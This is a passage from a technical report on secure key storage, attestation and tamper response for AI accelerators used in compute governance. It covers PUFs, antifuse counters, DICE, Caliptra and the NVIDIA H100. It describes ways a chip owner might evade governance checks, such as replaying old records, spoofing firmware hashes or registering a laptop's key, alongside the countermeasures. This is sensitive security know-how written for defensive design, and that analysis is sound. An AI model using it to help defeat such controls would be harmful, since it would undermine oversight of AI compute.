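Two newer memories may eventually replace it. Magnetoresistive memory (MRAM) stores a bit in two thin magnetic layers, which let more current through when they are magnetised in the same direction. Resistive memory (RRAM) stores a bit by forming or breaking a conducting path inside an insulator. In 2025 TSMC qualified a 16 nm MRAM for cars, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million write cycles, and a 12 nm RRAM for consumer products. A 5 nm MRAM and a 6 nm RRAM are still in development, and even those processes are a generation or more behind the ones used for the newest accelerators.

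MRAM would also give owners a new way to interfere. Tisha and Guin warn that an external magnetic field can flip its bits, so an owner could use a magnet to corrupt a stored licence record. This would help the owner only if the chip treated an unreadable record as blank, so the chip should stop when it cannot read the record.

A designer could put flash or MRAM on a small separate chip, made on an older process, beside the accelerator. But the key would then cross a connection between the two chips, and Rahman and colleagues argue for keeping key storage on the chip because data can be intercepted at the chip's boundary.

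### Memory that a battery keeps alive

Static RAM (SRAM) is the fast working memory on practically every processor. Each cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and each inverter holds the other's output steady. When the power stops, the bit is lost. A small battery can power the few hundred cells that hold a key during shipping, and disconnecting the battery erases the key. Bank security modules keep their keys this way. A flat battery also erases the key, and the accelerator loses its identity even though nobody has tampered with it.

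The erasure is not always complete. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years, so their values had burned into its SRAM. When someone switched it on again, about 90% of the relevant bits came up with their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. A designer can reduce this effect by regularly inverting the stored bits, so that no cell holds the same value for years. Rahman and colleagues also cite attacks that read battery-backed memory while it is powered, by heating its cells with a laser.

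### Key wrapping

An accelerator must store licences, usage records and perhaps several keys. It can encrypt all of these under one root key, K, and keep the result in an ordinary flash chip on the circuit board. Encrypting one key under another is called key wrapping.

B = Enc(K, data)

The chip writes B to the external flash. At the next start, the security processor reads B back and decrypts it internally. The owner can copy B but cannot decrypt it without K. An alarm that destroys the 256 bits of K also makes everything encrypted with K unreadable.

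Encryption has to come with a check against alteration. *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) describes a design for encrypting a chip's permanent memory. The design combines each data bit with a key bit using XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. This hides the data, but anyone who can flip a stored bit can flip the same bit of the decrypted data without knowing the key. Wrapping schemes therefore add a tag, a short value computed from the data and K. If the owner changes B, the tag no longer matches and the chip rejects B.

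The tag still matches if the owner puts back an old B, as in the usage meter example in the first section. Anderson points out the same risk in field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. Some load an encrypted configuration from outside and decrypt it with a key on the chip, and customers may be able to avoid an upgrade by reloading an old configuration.

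To detect an old copy, the chip can put a version number, n, inside the encrypted data and keep a counter on its own silicon:

Bₙ = Enc(K, n ‖ data)

The chip accepts a record only if the number inside it equals the counter. To save new data, such as a fresh licence, it takes three steps:

1. It writes Bₙ₊₁ to the external flash, next to Bₙ.
2. It advances the counter from n to n + 1.
3. It starts work under the new licence.

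If the owner later restores Bₙ, the chip rejects it because the number inside Bₙ is n and the counter is at n + 1. The owner cannot edit the number without invalidating the tag.

The order of the steps matters because the owner can cut the power at any moment. O'Gara and colleagues raise this danger for counters in general. If the chip advanced the counter before writing the record, a power cut in between would leave it with no valid record. In the order above, a cut after step 1 leaves the old record valid. The owner gains nothing from this, since the chip has not yet started work under the new licence.

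### Counting with bits that only go one way

Security now depends on a counter that the owner cannot turn back. Such a counter would be simple to build with rewritable memory on the main chip, but a leading-edge accelerator has only fuses or antifuses to build it from.

To advance a one-way counter, the chip burns one new bit for each step, and the count is the number of burned bits. The counter cannot use ordinary binary numbers because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean changing two bits from 1 back to 0, and a burned bit cannot be reset.

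A chip that uses one bit for each daily licence needs 5 × 365 = 1,825 bits over five years, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 antifuse bits in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie's firmware design was limited by a shortage of spare fuses, but that shortage applies only to existing chips, where the design has to use whatever fuses the manufacturer left over. A counter for daily licences would take up little more than 1% of the 163,840-bit array now available at 3 nm.

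A chip with many counters needs much more antifuse memory. Petrie's off-switch design spreads up to 10,000 independent security blocks across each accelerator. If every block had its own 2,000-bit counter, the chip would need 20 million antifuse bits, or more than 120 arrays of that size. In the main version of the design, each block instead generates a new random nonce for every licence, so it needs no permanent memory.

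Writing an antifuse also takes a high voltage, which usually comes from a circuit outside the block. Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that circuit, so the chip should read each new bit back before accepting the licence.

A usage meter changes too quickly for this, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running count in SRAM and saving it to flash at intervals. A capacitor would supply enough power for one last save when the electricity fails. They also mention a version without the capacitor, in which the chip rounds the count up each time it starts.

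Rounding up works with antifuses too. Suppose the chip burns one bit at every start and another after each 100 hours of running. The number of burned bits times 100 can then never be less than the hours worked. Five years of continuous use would take 438 bits, plus one for each restart. An owner who cut the power to avoid the meter would use up the allowance faster, since restarting every day would use 100 hours of it for each 24 hours of work. If the chip used the whole 163,840-bit array, it could record progress every 16 minutes for five years.

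### A key from manufacturing variation

A chip with a physical unclonable function (PUF) doesn't have to store its key while the power is off, because it can regenerate the key when needed from small manufacturing differences between its transistors. When an SRAM cell receives power, its two inverters push it toward opposite values, and a slight mismatch between them usually determines whether it settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way each time, but the pattern differs from chip to chip, so the PUF can derive a key from it. The same idea can extend to an enclosure, with the key derived from the enclosure's structure.

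Some cells are nearly balanced and settle differently from one start to the next. A single wrong bit would produce a completely different key, so the chip has to correct the errors. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings, or codewords, so unlike one another that the right one remains recognisable after a few of its bits have flipped. Once, in the factory, the chip enrols:

1. It reads its start-up pattern, w.
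2. It picks a random codeword, c.
3. It computes h = w XOR c and stores h, known as helper data. The owner may read h.

At every later start, it recovers the key:

1. It reads the pattern again and gets w′, which differs from w in a few places.
2. It computes w′ XOR h. The result is c, with bits flipped exactly where w′ differs from w.
3. It finds the nearest codeword, which is c if there were few enough errors.
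4. It computes c XOR h, which gives the original w, and hashes w to get the key.

The simplest code repeats a bit seven times, so its only codewords are 0000000 and 1111111. Suppose w is 0110100 and the chip picks 1111111, so h is 1001011. At the next start, the third and seventh cells have the wrong values, and w′ is 0100101. The chip computes w′ XOR h and gets 1101110. Five of the seven bits are 1s, so the chip takes the codeword to be 1111111 and XORs it with h to recover 0110100. An owner who has only h can narrow w down to 1001011 or 0110100, but can't tell which is right if every cell was equally likely to start as 0 or 1.

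Sevenfold repetition fails if four or more of the seven bits are wrong. If each bit is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is

P(bit fails) = Σ C(7, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.012

A 128-bit key needs all 128 groups to succeed:

P(key fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.0121)¹²⁸ ≈ 0.79

So the chip would fail to recover its key at about four starts in five. Adding more repetition lowers the failure rate only slowly. With fifteen copies of each bit, the chip would use 1,920 cells and still fail at 7.5% of starts. Adding a second code to correct the errors that repetition misses works better. The Golay code, for example, turns 12 bits into 23 and corrects up to three errors among them. With this code and sevenfold repetition, the chip would need 1,771 cells and fail at about one start in 575.

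### How reliable PUFs are

Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, compared 37 published "software PUFs", which use memory and circuits already present in ordinary devices. Among designs that read SRAM at start-up, readings of the same chip reportedly differed in zero to 9.61% of their bits. At a 10% error rate, sevenfold repetition alone would fail to recover a 128-bit key at about 30% of starts. Adding the Golay code would reduce failures to about one in 190,000 starts.

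The design that reached zero errors used cells chosen in advance. Its developers wrote a 1 to every cell, cut the power briefly, and kept the cells that had flipped to 0, since these were the most strongly biased toward 0. Other circuits are noisier. In a PUF based on the errors of an overclocked graphics processor, an average of 9.91% of bits changed between readings. In one based on a video-encoding circuit, up to 33% changed. The studies used different test conditions, so these figures are only roughly comparable. *A Self-Regulated and Reconfigurable CMOS Physically Unclonable Function Featuring Zero-Overhead Stabilization* (2021) argues for making the raw cells more stable, because that improves every later stage.

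PUFs also differ in how quickly and when they can be read. SRAM start-up patterns take milliseconds to seconds to read, and can normally be read only while the device is starting. This restriction matters little for a device key, because the security processor can regenerate the key once at each start. PUFs that wait for ordinary main memory to lose its contents can take from one to six minutes.

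Researchers have studied secrecy less than reliability. Li and Merchant found that few studies measured how much the helper data reveal, or how much randomness remains after error correction. The loss of randomness can be severe if the cells favour one value. In one SRAM design in their survey, the patterns of different chips differed in 42.64% of bits, whereas perfectly random patterns would differ in 50%. Cells that start as 1 about 70% of the time would produce this result.

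Such a bias would make the sevenfold repetition code insecure. Each group of seven bits in h is either a copy of w or its exact opposite. If the cells favour 1, a group with mostly 1s is probably the copy, and an owner who guesses on that basis is right about 87% of the time. A first guess at all 128 groups would succeed about once in 31 million tries, compared with once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a properly random 128-bit key. The owner can then test less likely guesses on a computer until one fits the chip's public key. Designers therefore have to measure and remove the bias, for example by discarding some of the cells.

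Li and Merchant also warn that an attacker who controls the operating system, firmware or driver may be able to query a software PUF repeatedly, change voltages or timings, replay earlier responses, or alter the helper data. An accelerator's owner normally controls the operating system and driver, so a PUF for chip governance would need its own cells, which only the security processor can reach, and a check that the helper data have not changed.

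Even then, the manufacturer would have to keep testing. Anderson observes that a PUF relies on variation that the factory is trying to eliminate, so a change in the manufacturing process could suddenly make a design insecure. Li and Merchant want PUFs tested under different operating conditions and as they age. These tests matter for an accelerator, which runs hot for years after enrolment.

### Choosing a place for the root key

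| Technology | What holds the bit | Can the chip rewrite or erase it? | Available on leading-edge processes? | Value present without power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | A connection or gap in the printed circuit | No | Yes | Yes, the same on every chip |
| Fuse | An intact or broken strip | Only from 0 to 1; burning every bit destroys a key | Yes | Yes, and visible under an electron microscope |
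| Antifuse | An intact or punctured insulator | Only from 0 to 1; burning every bit destroys a key | Yes, including 3 nm | Yes, but harder to see |
| Flash | Electrons on a floating gate | Yes, with gradual wear | No; unlikely beyond 28 nm | Yes |
| MRAM and RRAM | Magnetisation, or a conducting path | Yes | Not yet; 5 and 6 nm versions in development | Yes |
| Battery-backed SRAM | A loop of two powered inverters | Yes, and cutting the power erases it | Yes, with an external battery | Only while the battery lasts, apart from traces |
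| SRAM PUF | Small mismatches between transistors | No | Yes | Not as stored data |

For an accelerator made at 3 nm, this leaves antifuses, a PUF or battery-backed SRAM for the root key. Antifuses return the same bits every time and need no battery, but the key stays in the chip when the power is off, and anyone who can find it there can read it. With a PUF, the owner has to attack the chip while it is running, when its alarms can also work. Nobody can choose the value a PUF produces, however, so it cannot hold the authority's public key or a counter, and the chip would still need antifuses or mask ROM for those.

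A PUF key is also hard to erase. The chip can delete its helper data, but the owner may have already copied them, and deletion doesn't change the transistors. A designer could store the root key in antifuses, encrypted under a key from the PUF. The owner would then have to both read the antifuses and recover the PUF's key from the running chip. The chip could also destroy the root key by burning the remaining antifuses. However, an accelerator whose PUF drifts too far with age would permanently lose its identity.

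## How a chip creates, registers and uses a key without revealing it

Antifuses and PUFs can keep a key secret from the chip's owner once the chip has left the factory. But by then several companies have handled the chip, and any of them might have copied the key. An owner who bought a copy would not need to extract the key from the chip with a microscope.

In many designs, the fuses hold a random number, the root secret, and the chip computes its device key from that number each time it starts. The same number always produces the same key, so anyone who has the root secret can compute the device key.

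### Who could have kept a copy

A manufacturer can generate the root secret on a computer in the factory and burn it into the chip. Flashbots calls this key injection and cites as an example a secret in Intel's SGX, a TEE for ordinary processors. Whoever runs the computer can keep a copy, and examining the chip won't show whether they did. Flashbots rejects key injection for that reason, and O'Gara and colleagues also consider it less secure than generating the key on the chip.

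To generate its own key, a chip needs a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. Flashbots suggests wiring the key's storage so that only this circuit can write to it. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor in its consumer devices, creates a key this way and burns it into fuses.

This removes the need to trust the factory's computer, but not the need to trust the chip's designers, who could build a random number generator whose output looks random to everyone except them. Flashbots notes that an inspector can sample the generator's output and check its distribution, which should expose a faulty generator but probably not a carefully rigged one.

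CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, now at version 2.1, specifies an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. It lets manufacturers load the secret into the chip, generate it there, or combine a number from outside with one from the chip. To generate the secret on the chip, the factory sets a request bit and powers up the chip. The boot code confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, takes 512 bits from the random number generator and passes them to the circuit that controls the fuses. The factory then burns those bits into the fuses.

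| How the chip gets its root secret | Who could have kept a copy |
|---|---|
| Loaded in from outside | Whoever generated it, anyone with access to their computers or to the link with the chip, and anyone who read the chip before the factory locked it |
| Generated on the chip | Anyone who read the chip before the factory locked it, and a designer who had rigged the generator |
| Outside number combined with the chip's own | Anyone who read the result before the factory locked the chip, or who obtained both numbers |
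| Measured from a PUF | Anyone who read the PUF before the factory locked the chip |

Flashbots also suggests creating the key late, perhaps only when the chip reaches its operator, so that companies earlier in the supply chain never have access to it. That would suit a cloud customer who doesn't trust the factory. But it would be risky for chip governance, where the operator is the owner. An owner left alone with a new chip could generate a key on a laptop and register it as the chip's.

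### Certificates and the registry of keys

The manufacturer therefore has to be sure that it is certifying a key from inside a real chip. In Caliptra, certification takes four steps:

1. The chip computes its key pair from the root secret.
2. It writes a certificate request, which contains the public key, into memory that the factory's equipment can read.
3. The equipment passes the request to a hardware security module, which holds the manufacturer's own private key.
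4. The module signs a certificate for the public key.

The chip's private key stays inside the chip, but someone who controlled the connection between the chip and the module could replace the chip's request with their own. They would then receive a genuine certificate for a private key on their laptop. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider this attack and the possibility that someone loads the same secret into several chips. It says version 2.0 protects the integrity of the requests, which version 1.0 did not fully do.

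A certificate shows that the manufacturer made a chip, but not who should have it. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting each public key in a registry, so that an authority can check a chip's attestations against a record of ownership. Flashbots describes attestation services that already receive a database of public keys and chip details collected during manufacture. An authority would need to add the buyer, the delivery address and any later sale to that database.

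Suppose a chip replies with a valid attestation from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. The registry might show that the manufacturer sold the chip to a company other than the data centre's operator, and the authority could then ask both companies how the chip got there.

The registry's sales records might have to stay secret, but the registry's accuracy matters more. If an owner bribed someone to register a laptop's key in place of a chip's, the laptop could impersonate that chip for as long as the entry remained. Counting the entries would not reveal the swap, because there would still be one key per chip. An inspector could detect the swap by connecting directly to the chip, which would answer using a key that was not in the registry.

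### Closing the test ports

Factories test chips by reading and setting circuits that nobody should be able to access later. A debug port such as JTAG, the most common kind, can let an engineer halt a processor and read its memory. If the factory left that port open, an owner might be able to read the key with inexpensive equipment.

Caliptra restricts access according to the chip's lifecycle stage. While the fuses are blank, engineers can use the debug port freely because the chip holds no secret yet. In the manufacturing stage, the port locks at power-up, and the factory programs the root secret and collects the certificate request only after that. Production chips keep the port locked and turn off the remaining factory functions.

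Engineers still have to examine chips that fail in the field, so they need a way to reopen a production chip's debug port. Caliptra clears its stored keys and replaces the root secret with a publicly known test value before it opens the port. The chip cannot return to its locked state without a complete restart. An owner who managed to trigger the unlocking could inspect the chip but would not find its secret keys.

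*Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard from the Trusted Computing Group, similarly requires that any attempt to read the root secret while debugging is on either fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros.

### Signing without fetching the key

After shipment, the chip must be able to use the key thousands of times without revealing it to the software that requests signatures. Caliptra keeps its keys in a key vault, a set of numbered hardware slots connected to the cryptographic circuits. According to a 2023 presentation at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, no firmware, including the chip's own boot code, can access the keys in the vault.

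To answer an attestation request, the security processor's firmware can assemble the report and select which slot's key the signing circuit will use. The circuit reads the key over its own wires, signs the report and returns only the signature.

The firmware has only the key's slot number, not the key itself. An owner who took over the firmware through a bug could request signatures for as long as they controlled the chip. They could not copy the key to a laptop in another country, so location checks would still measure the distance to the chip.

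The owner could still do a lot of harm with such requests. A signing circuit cannot tell a true report from a false one, so firmware that signed any number the host sent would be almost as useful to a cheat as a stolen key. The firmware must therefore assemble each report itself and let the host choose only the nonce. Because this safeguard depends on the firmware, the authority has a reason to want a different signing key whenever the firmware changes.

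### A different key for each version of the firmware

The Trusted Computing Group's standard, usually called DICE, makes the attestation key depend on the firmware. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a message to produce a fixed-length number. Someone without the secret can't predict this number or use it to recover the secret.

Let S₀ be the root secret, F₁ the first piece of firmware, F₂ the second, and H(F) the hash of a piece of firmware. Then

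S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(F₁))

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(F₂))

and so on for each later piece. The standard itself defines the S₁ step, which fixed code carries out after each reset. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed specification now at version 2.6, repeats the calculation whenever one program hands over to the next.

The fixed code hashes F₁ and computes S₁. It then blocks access to S₀ until the next reset, erases any remnants of S₀ from memory, and starts F₁, passing it S₁. F₁ does the same for F₂, passing it S₂ but not S₁. At any stage, the firmware can use its own secret as the seed for a key pair.

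If the owner changes one byte of F₂ to switch off a usage meter, the hash of F₂ changes, so the chip computes a different S₂ and a different attestation key. Even if the altered firmware includes a copy of the original hash, which is public, it can't compute the original S₂ without S₁, which became inaccessible before the altered code began to run.

The authority can detect altered firmware because each layer certifies the next. F₁ uses its private key to sign a certificate that contains F₂'s public key and the hash of F₂. The certificate for altered firmware would therefore contain a hash that is not on the list of approved versions.

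The same mechanism helps after a leak. If a bug in version 5 of F₂ exposes its attestation key, version 6 will have a new key that the owner cannot compute from the old one. The owner can keep signing with the leaked key, but that key's certificate lists version 5, and the authority can stop accepting that version. A leak of S₁ would be much worse, because the owner could then compute S₂ for every version of F₂, including those not yet written.

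A new F₁ changes every key above it, so the Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers decide how often to replace it. Some devices also let the manufacturer update the normally fixed code that performs the first calculation. The chip does not measure that code, so updating it doesn't change S₁, and the authority has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

A chip can comply with DICE without keeping its root secret from its owner. The standard says that normally only the chip's DICE circuitry has access to this secret, but it allows the manufacturer or the owner to know it too, depending on how the secret got into the chip. A regulator would have to require explicitly that the owner not know it.

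### How NVIDIA's H100 does it

NVIDIA has published diagrams of the H100's security processors, but few details of what each one does. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the system by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They studied the H100's confidential mode, in which the GPU's TEE protects a cloud customer's data from the operator of the machine.

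Three small processors inside the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks firmware for the others. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and negotiates temporary encryption keys with the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) appears to produce the attestation reports. Only SEC2 can read the device key, which NVIDIA calls the device identity key and burns into fuses during manufacture.

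Starting the GPU takes these steps:

1. On boards that have one, a separate Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's fixed boot code checks it too.
2. The driver loads the GSP's firmware into ordinary memory and sends the FSP its address, hashes and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first part of that firmware, verifies NVIDIA's signature and allows it to run.
4. The first part copies the rest into the GPU, verifies it and starts the GSP.
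5. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum.

The driver runs on the host computer, so an owner could make it supply altered firmware. The FSP should reject that firmware because the signature would not match. Copying the firmware before checking it also stops the owner from swapping the file after it passes the check.

The GPU then follows a process similar to DICE. It derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of the firmware, and signs a certificate for that key with the device identity key. The attestation key signs the reports. Separate keys encrypt the customer's data. The GSP and the driver agree on a fresh master secret and derive 44 temporary keys from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU.

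An inspector who wants to check an H100 receives a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Supplied by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The attestation key, which depends on the firmware |
| Device identity | GPU | The identity key of this particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | The NVIDIA authority that certifies individual GPUs |
| Model | Driver | The NVIDIA authority for this model of GPU |
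| Root | Driver, but replaced by the inspector's own copy | NVIDIA itself |

The inspector can check each certificate's signature with the public key in the row below it. The exception is the root certificate, which is signed with its own key, so its signature doesn't show that it came from NVIDIA. If the inspector accepted the driver's copy of the root certificate, an owner could make a fake one and build a consistent chain on it. NVIDIA's checking program therefore uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been withdrawn.

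The attestation report contains 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, along with its size and format. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The checking program uses these versions to download the matching lists of correct values, signed by NVIDIA.

In NVIDIA's normal arrangement, the checking program runs inside the cloud customer's virtual machine. The customer can trust that machine, but an authority checking the chip's owner could not, because the owner could rewrite the program to report success. The authority would have to run the checks on its own computer and would itself have to add the nonce, the registry and the timing.

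### What the host computer can still see

A host computer controls a GPU partly by reading and writing the GPU's registers, which are small storage locations for settings and status. The host reaches the H100's registers through a 16 MB range of addresses. NVIDIA says that in confidential mode a firewall blocks access to most of this range. Gu and colleagues tested this claim by trying to read the whole range four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

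| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall works, although a zero could also mean that nothing exists at that address. NVIDIA has not documented the purpose of most registers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 1,042 readable fields are harmless. Gu and colleagues do not report finding a key in them, but they ask NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why the host needs them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones an owner could change.

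Researchers found other information exposed in ordinary memory, including the order and status of commands sent to the GSP. An operator could use this information to learn about a customer's work and perhaps to repeat or skip commands. These leaks matter more to the customer than to a regulator because they do not expose the device key.

Several facts that a regulator would want are still missing. Gu and colleagues establish that the identity key goes into fuses in the factory, but not whether the chip generates it or a computer loads it in. NVIDIA's own sources differ on which processor handles attestation. A company talk assigned it to the FSP, the patents assign it to SEC2, and the device identity certificate refers to the boot code of the GSP. Gu and colleagues point out that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security as long as both are trusted. It would still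 matter to anyone testing how well the key is isolated, because they would need to know which circuits can reach it.

### Blackwell and later chips

Gu and colleagues tested only H100s. From NVIDIA's driver code, they infer that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, which suggests NVIDIA is moving more of the early security work into SEC2. They do not cover Vera Rubin. The most detailed public account therefore describes a generation that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not attest. Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which it does attest, are less well understood.

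In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance of a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell model. In confidential mode, the B200s encrypt traffic between GPUs, which the H100 left unencrypted for speed. Data to and from the host still passes through shared memory in encrypted form, much as on the H100. With well-chosen settings, running AI models was about 1% to 3% slower than with the mode off, and training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.

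An authority that relied on the register firewall would have to require confidential mode, which slows training. On a billion-dollar cluster, the measured slowdown is equivalent to losing more than $100 million worth of hardware. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed that NVIDIA's security guarantees hold.

### Caliptra as an open alternative

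Outsiders can examine much more of Caliptra, a project Microsoft founded in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. Anyone can read its firmware and the code that describes its circuits. NVIDIA's accelerators do not necessarily use the design, and Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's own processors in the H100 instead.

Caliptra would take up little room on an accelerator. According to Microsoft, the complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in the cryptographic circuits, the key vault and the logic that moves keys. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is under 7 million transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100.

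The fuses in a Caliptra chip hold the root secret only in encrypted form. At each full power-up, the hardware decrypts it with an obfuscation key built into the chip's logic, derives the device key, and immediately clears the decrypted secret. An owner who read the fuses under a microscope would also have to find the obfuscation key. However, a whole class of chips shares the same obfuscation key, so finding it once would help the owner with every chip in that class, although they would still have to read each chip's fuses separately.

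Caliptra also offers a partial remedy for secrets copied in the factory. The buyer can have the chip burn one or two more 16-byte numbers into its fuses, and the chip derives a second identity from these numbers and the root secret. A thief who copied the root secret before delivery cannot compute the second identity. CHIPS Alliance warns that the buyer must register this identity in a way the thief cannot intercept, because until then the thief can impersonate the chip.

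This feature assumes that the buyer wants to keep thieves out. In chip governance, the buyer might instead buy the root secret from a thief. A buyer who had also chosen the added numbers could then come close to reconstructing the second identity, so the authority would want its own representative to supervise this step.

If nobody can replace a chip's key, the chip also needs protection in case someone later breaks the signature scheme that the key uses. Caliptra certificates carry two signatures, one from a conventional scheme and one from ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. If the authority requires both signatures to be valid, a forger would have to break both schemes.

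Researchers can read the code that clears the root secret, simulate it and look for mistakes. Flashbots notes that if the circuit description is available, existing tools can also check some defences against side channels, which are unintended signals such as variations in power use. Researchers cannot easily check whether a finished chip matches the published code. Caliptra's specification leaves out the physical layout, the analogue circuits, the physical defences and the factory's testing, all of which the chip's manufacturer supplies.

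The manufacturer could not simply publish the layout either. Foundries such as TSMC treat the design rules for their processes as trade secrets, and their confidentiality agreements cover layouts made with those rules. Flashbots found that the most advanced process with open rules was 130 nm, decades behind the processes used for AI accelerators. OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust project, publishes much of its design but keeps its layout closed so it can use more advanced processes.

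### A true signature on false data

All of these designs rely on the signing circuit receiving accurate measurements. In Caliptra's passive mode, other parts of the chip load their own firmware, hash it and send Caliptra the hash. If an owner can make the chip run altered firmware but send the hash of the approved version, Caliptra will sign the false report.

DICE does not help here, because it derives the key from the hash it receives without examining the firmware itself. If it receives the approved hash, it produces the approved attestation key, which the altered firmware can then use. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats includes an expert attacker who manipulates measurements on their way to Caliptra or makes the rest of the chip send false ones, but the table's space for a countermeasure is blank.

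A correct hash can also become misleading. It records the firmware that the chip loaded, so if the owner later exploits a bug to take control of that firmware, the next attestation will still show the approved version.

Caliptra's newer subsystem mode closes part of the gap. Caliptra itself receives and checks both its own firmware and the main controller's before they run, and the controller needs Caliptra's authorisation for the rest of the chip's firmware. But a usage meter has to sit near the circuits whose work it counts, and wires carry its readings to the security processor. If an owner could cut one of those wires or hold it at zero, the processor would put a genuine signature on a total that had stopped rising.

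## Detecting tampering, erasing keys and inspecting chips

An owner has to get inside the accelerator before they can cut the wire from a usage meter or probe the circuits that hold the device key. A designer can make getting inside expensive, make it leave marks that an inspector will find, or make it destroy the key.

O'Gara and colleagues define a term for each approach. Tamper-resistant protection makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. Tamper-evident protection does not prevent a break-in, but lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that one has occurred. Tamper-responding protection detects the intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, so the term means little unless one specifies the attackers.

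In CNAS's terms, tamper resistance is probably enough against a minimally adversarial owner, and tamper evidence can deter a covertly adversarial one if inspectors have access. Protecting the key from an openly adversarial owner requires a chip that responds to tampering on its own, before the attacker reaches the key.

### How the IBM coprocessors erase their keys

Banks have used tamper-responding hardware for decades. In their first security modules, according to *Tamper Resistance*, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. This didn't stop an attacker who cut through the side of the case, so later modules needed a wall that could detect a cut anywhere.

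IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had such a wall. Its outer layer was a urethane sheet carrying four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting inwards would have trouble finding the conductors. An aluminium shield beneath the sheet blocked radio signals that might reveal what the module was computing. The shield enclosed the processor, the key memory and the alarm circuits.

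If someone drills into a module of this kind, the following happens:

1. The drill breaks a conductor or joins two together, which changes the electrical resistance of the mesh.
2. The alarm circuit detects the change. A battery powers it when the module is unplugged.
3. The circuit erases the static RAM that holds the master key, and with it the means of reading anything encrypted under that key.

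The mesh cannot detect every kind of interference. Below about −20 °C, static RAM keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, so a key could still be readable after the module had supposedly erased it. Ionising radiation can also make data persist in memory. Better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms.

Anderson and several students spent much of 2000 to 2005 trying to break the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which let someone with access to the host computer extract PINs or keys by sending a series of permitted commands. An enclosure around an accelerator likewise could not protect a key from a flaw in the firmware that uses the key.

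A bank that triggers the alarm by accident can reload its keys from a copy in a safe. An accelerator's owner must not have such a copy, so an accelerator that erases its keys has no identity until the manufacturer or the authority gives it a new one.

### FIPS 140-3 and the products at Level 4

The US government grades cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3, the current version of a standard with four security levels. Level 3 hardware should prevent tampering, and the module must identify each person who seeks access, according to Channel Post MEA's *Axis Launches First FIPS 140-3-compliant Device*. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes Level 4 modules as fully hardened, with protection against environmental attacks. An attacker might, for example, push the temperature or supply voltage outside its normal range.

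Anderson found a huge gap in security between the top two levels of the standard's earlier versions, and experts could often break Level 3 devices easily. If a regulator accepted Level 3 for an accelerator's key, the key might be protected by a solid block of epoxy with no tamper-sensing mesh.

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach Level 4. In *Part II* of a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices at that level in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They include IBM's 4769, which sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists at Level 4, and its successor, the 4770. *Certificate #4558* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the programme, describes the 4770 as an expansion card whose firmware runs inside a tamper-responding boundary. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021)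 covers Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, a Level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets immediately if someone tampers with it.

All of these certificates were issued under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST moves such certificates to a historical list after 21 September 2026 and then no longer accepts the modules for new federal systems. IBM has submitted two versions of the 4770 under FIPS 140-3. Both were still in review on 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which doesn't show the level each vendor is seeking. Private Machines' next model, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

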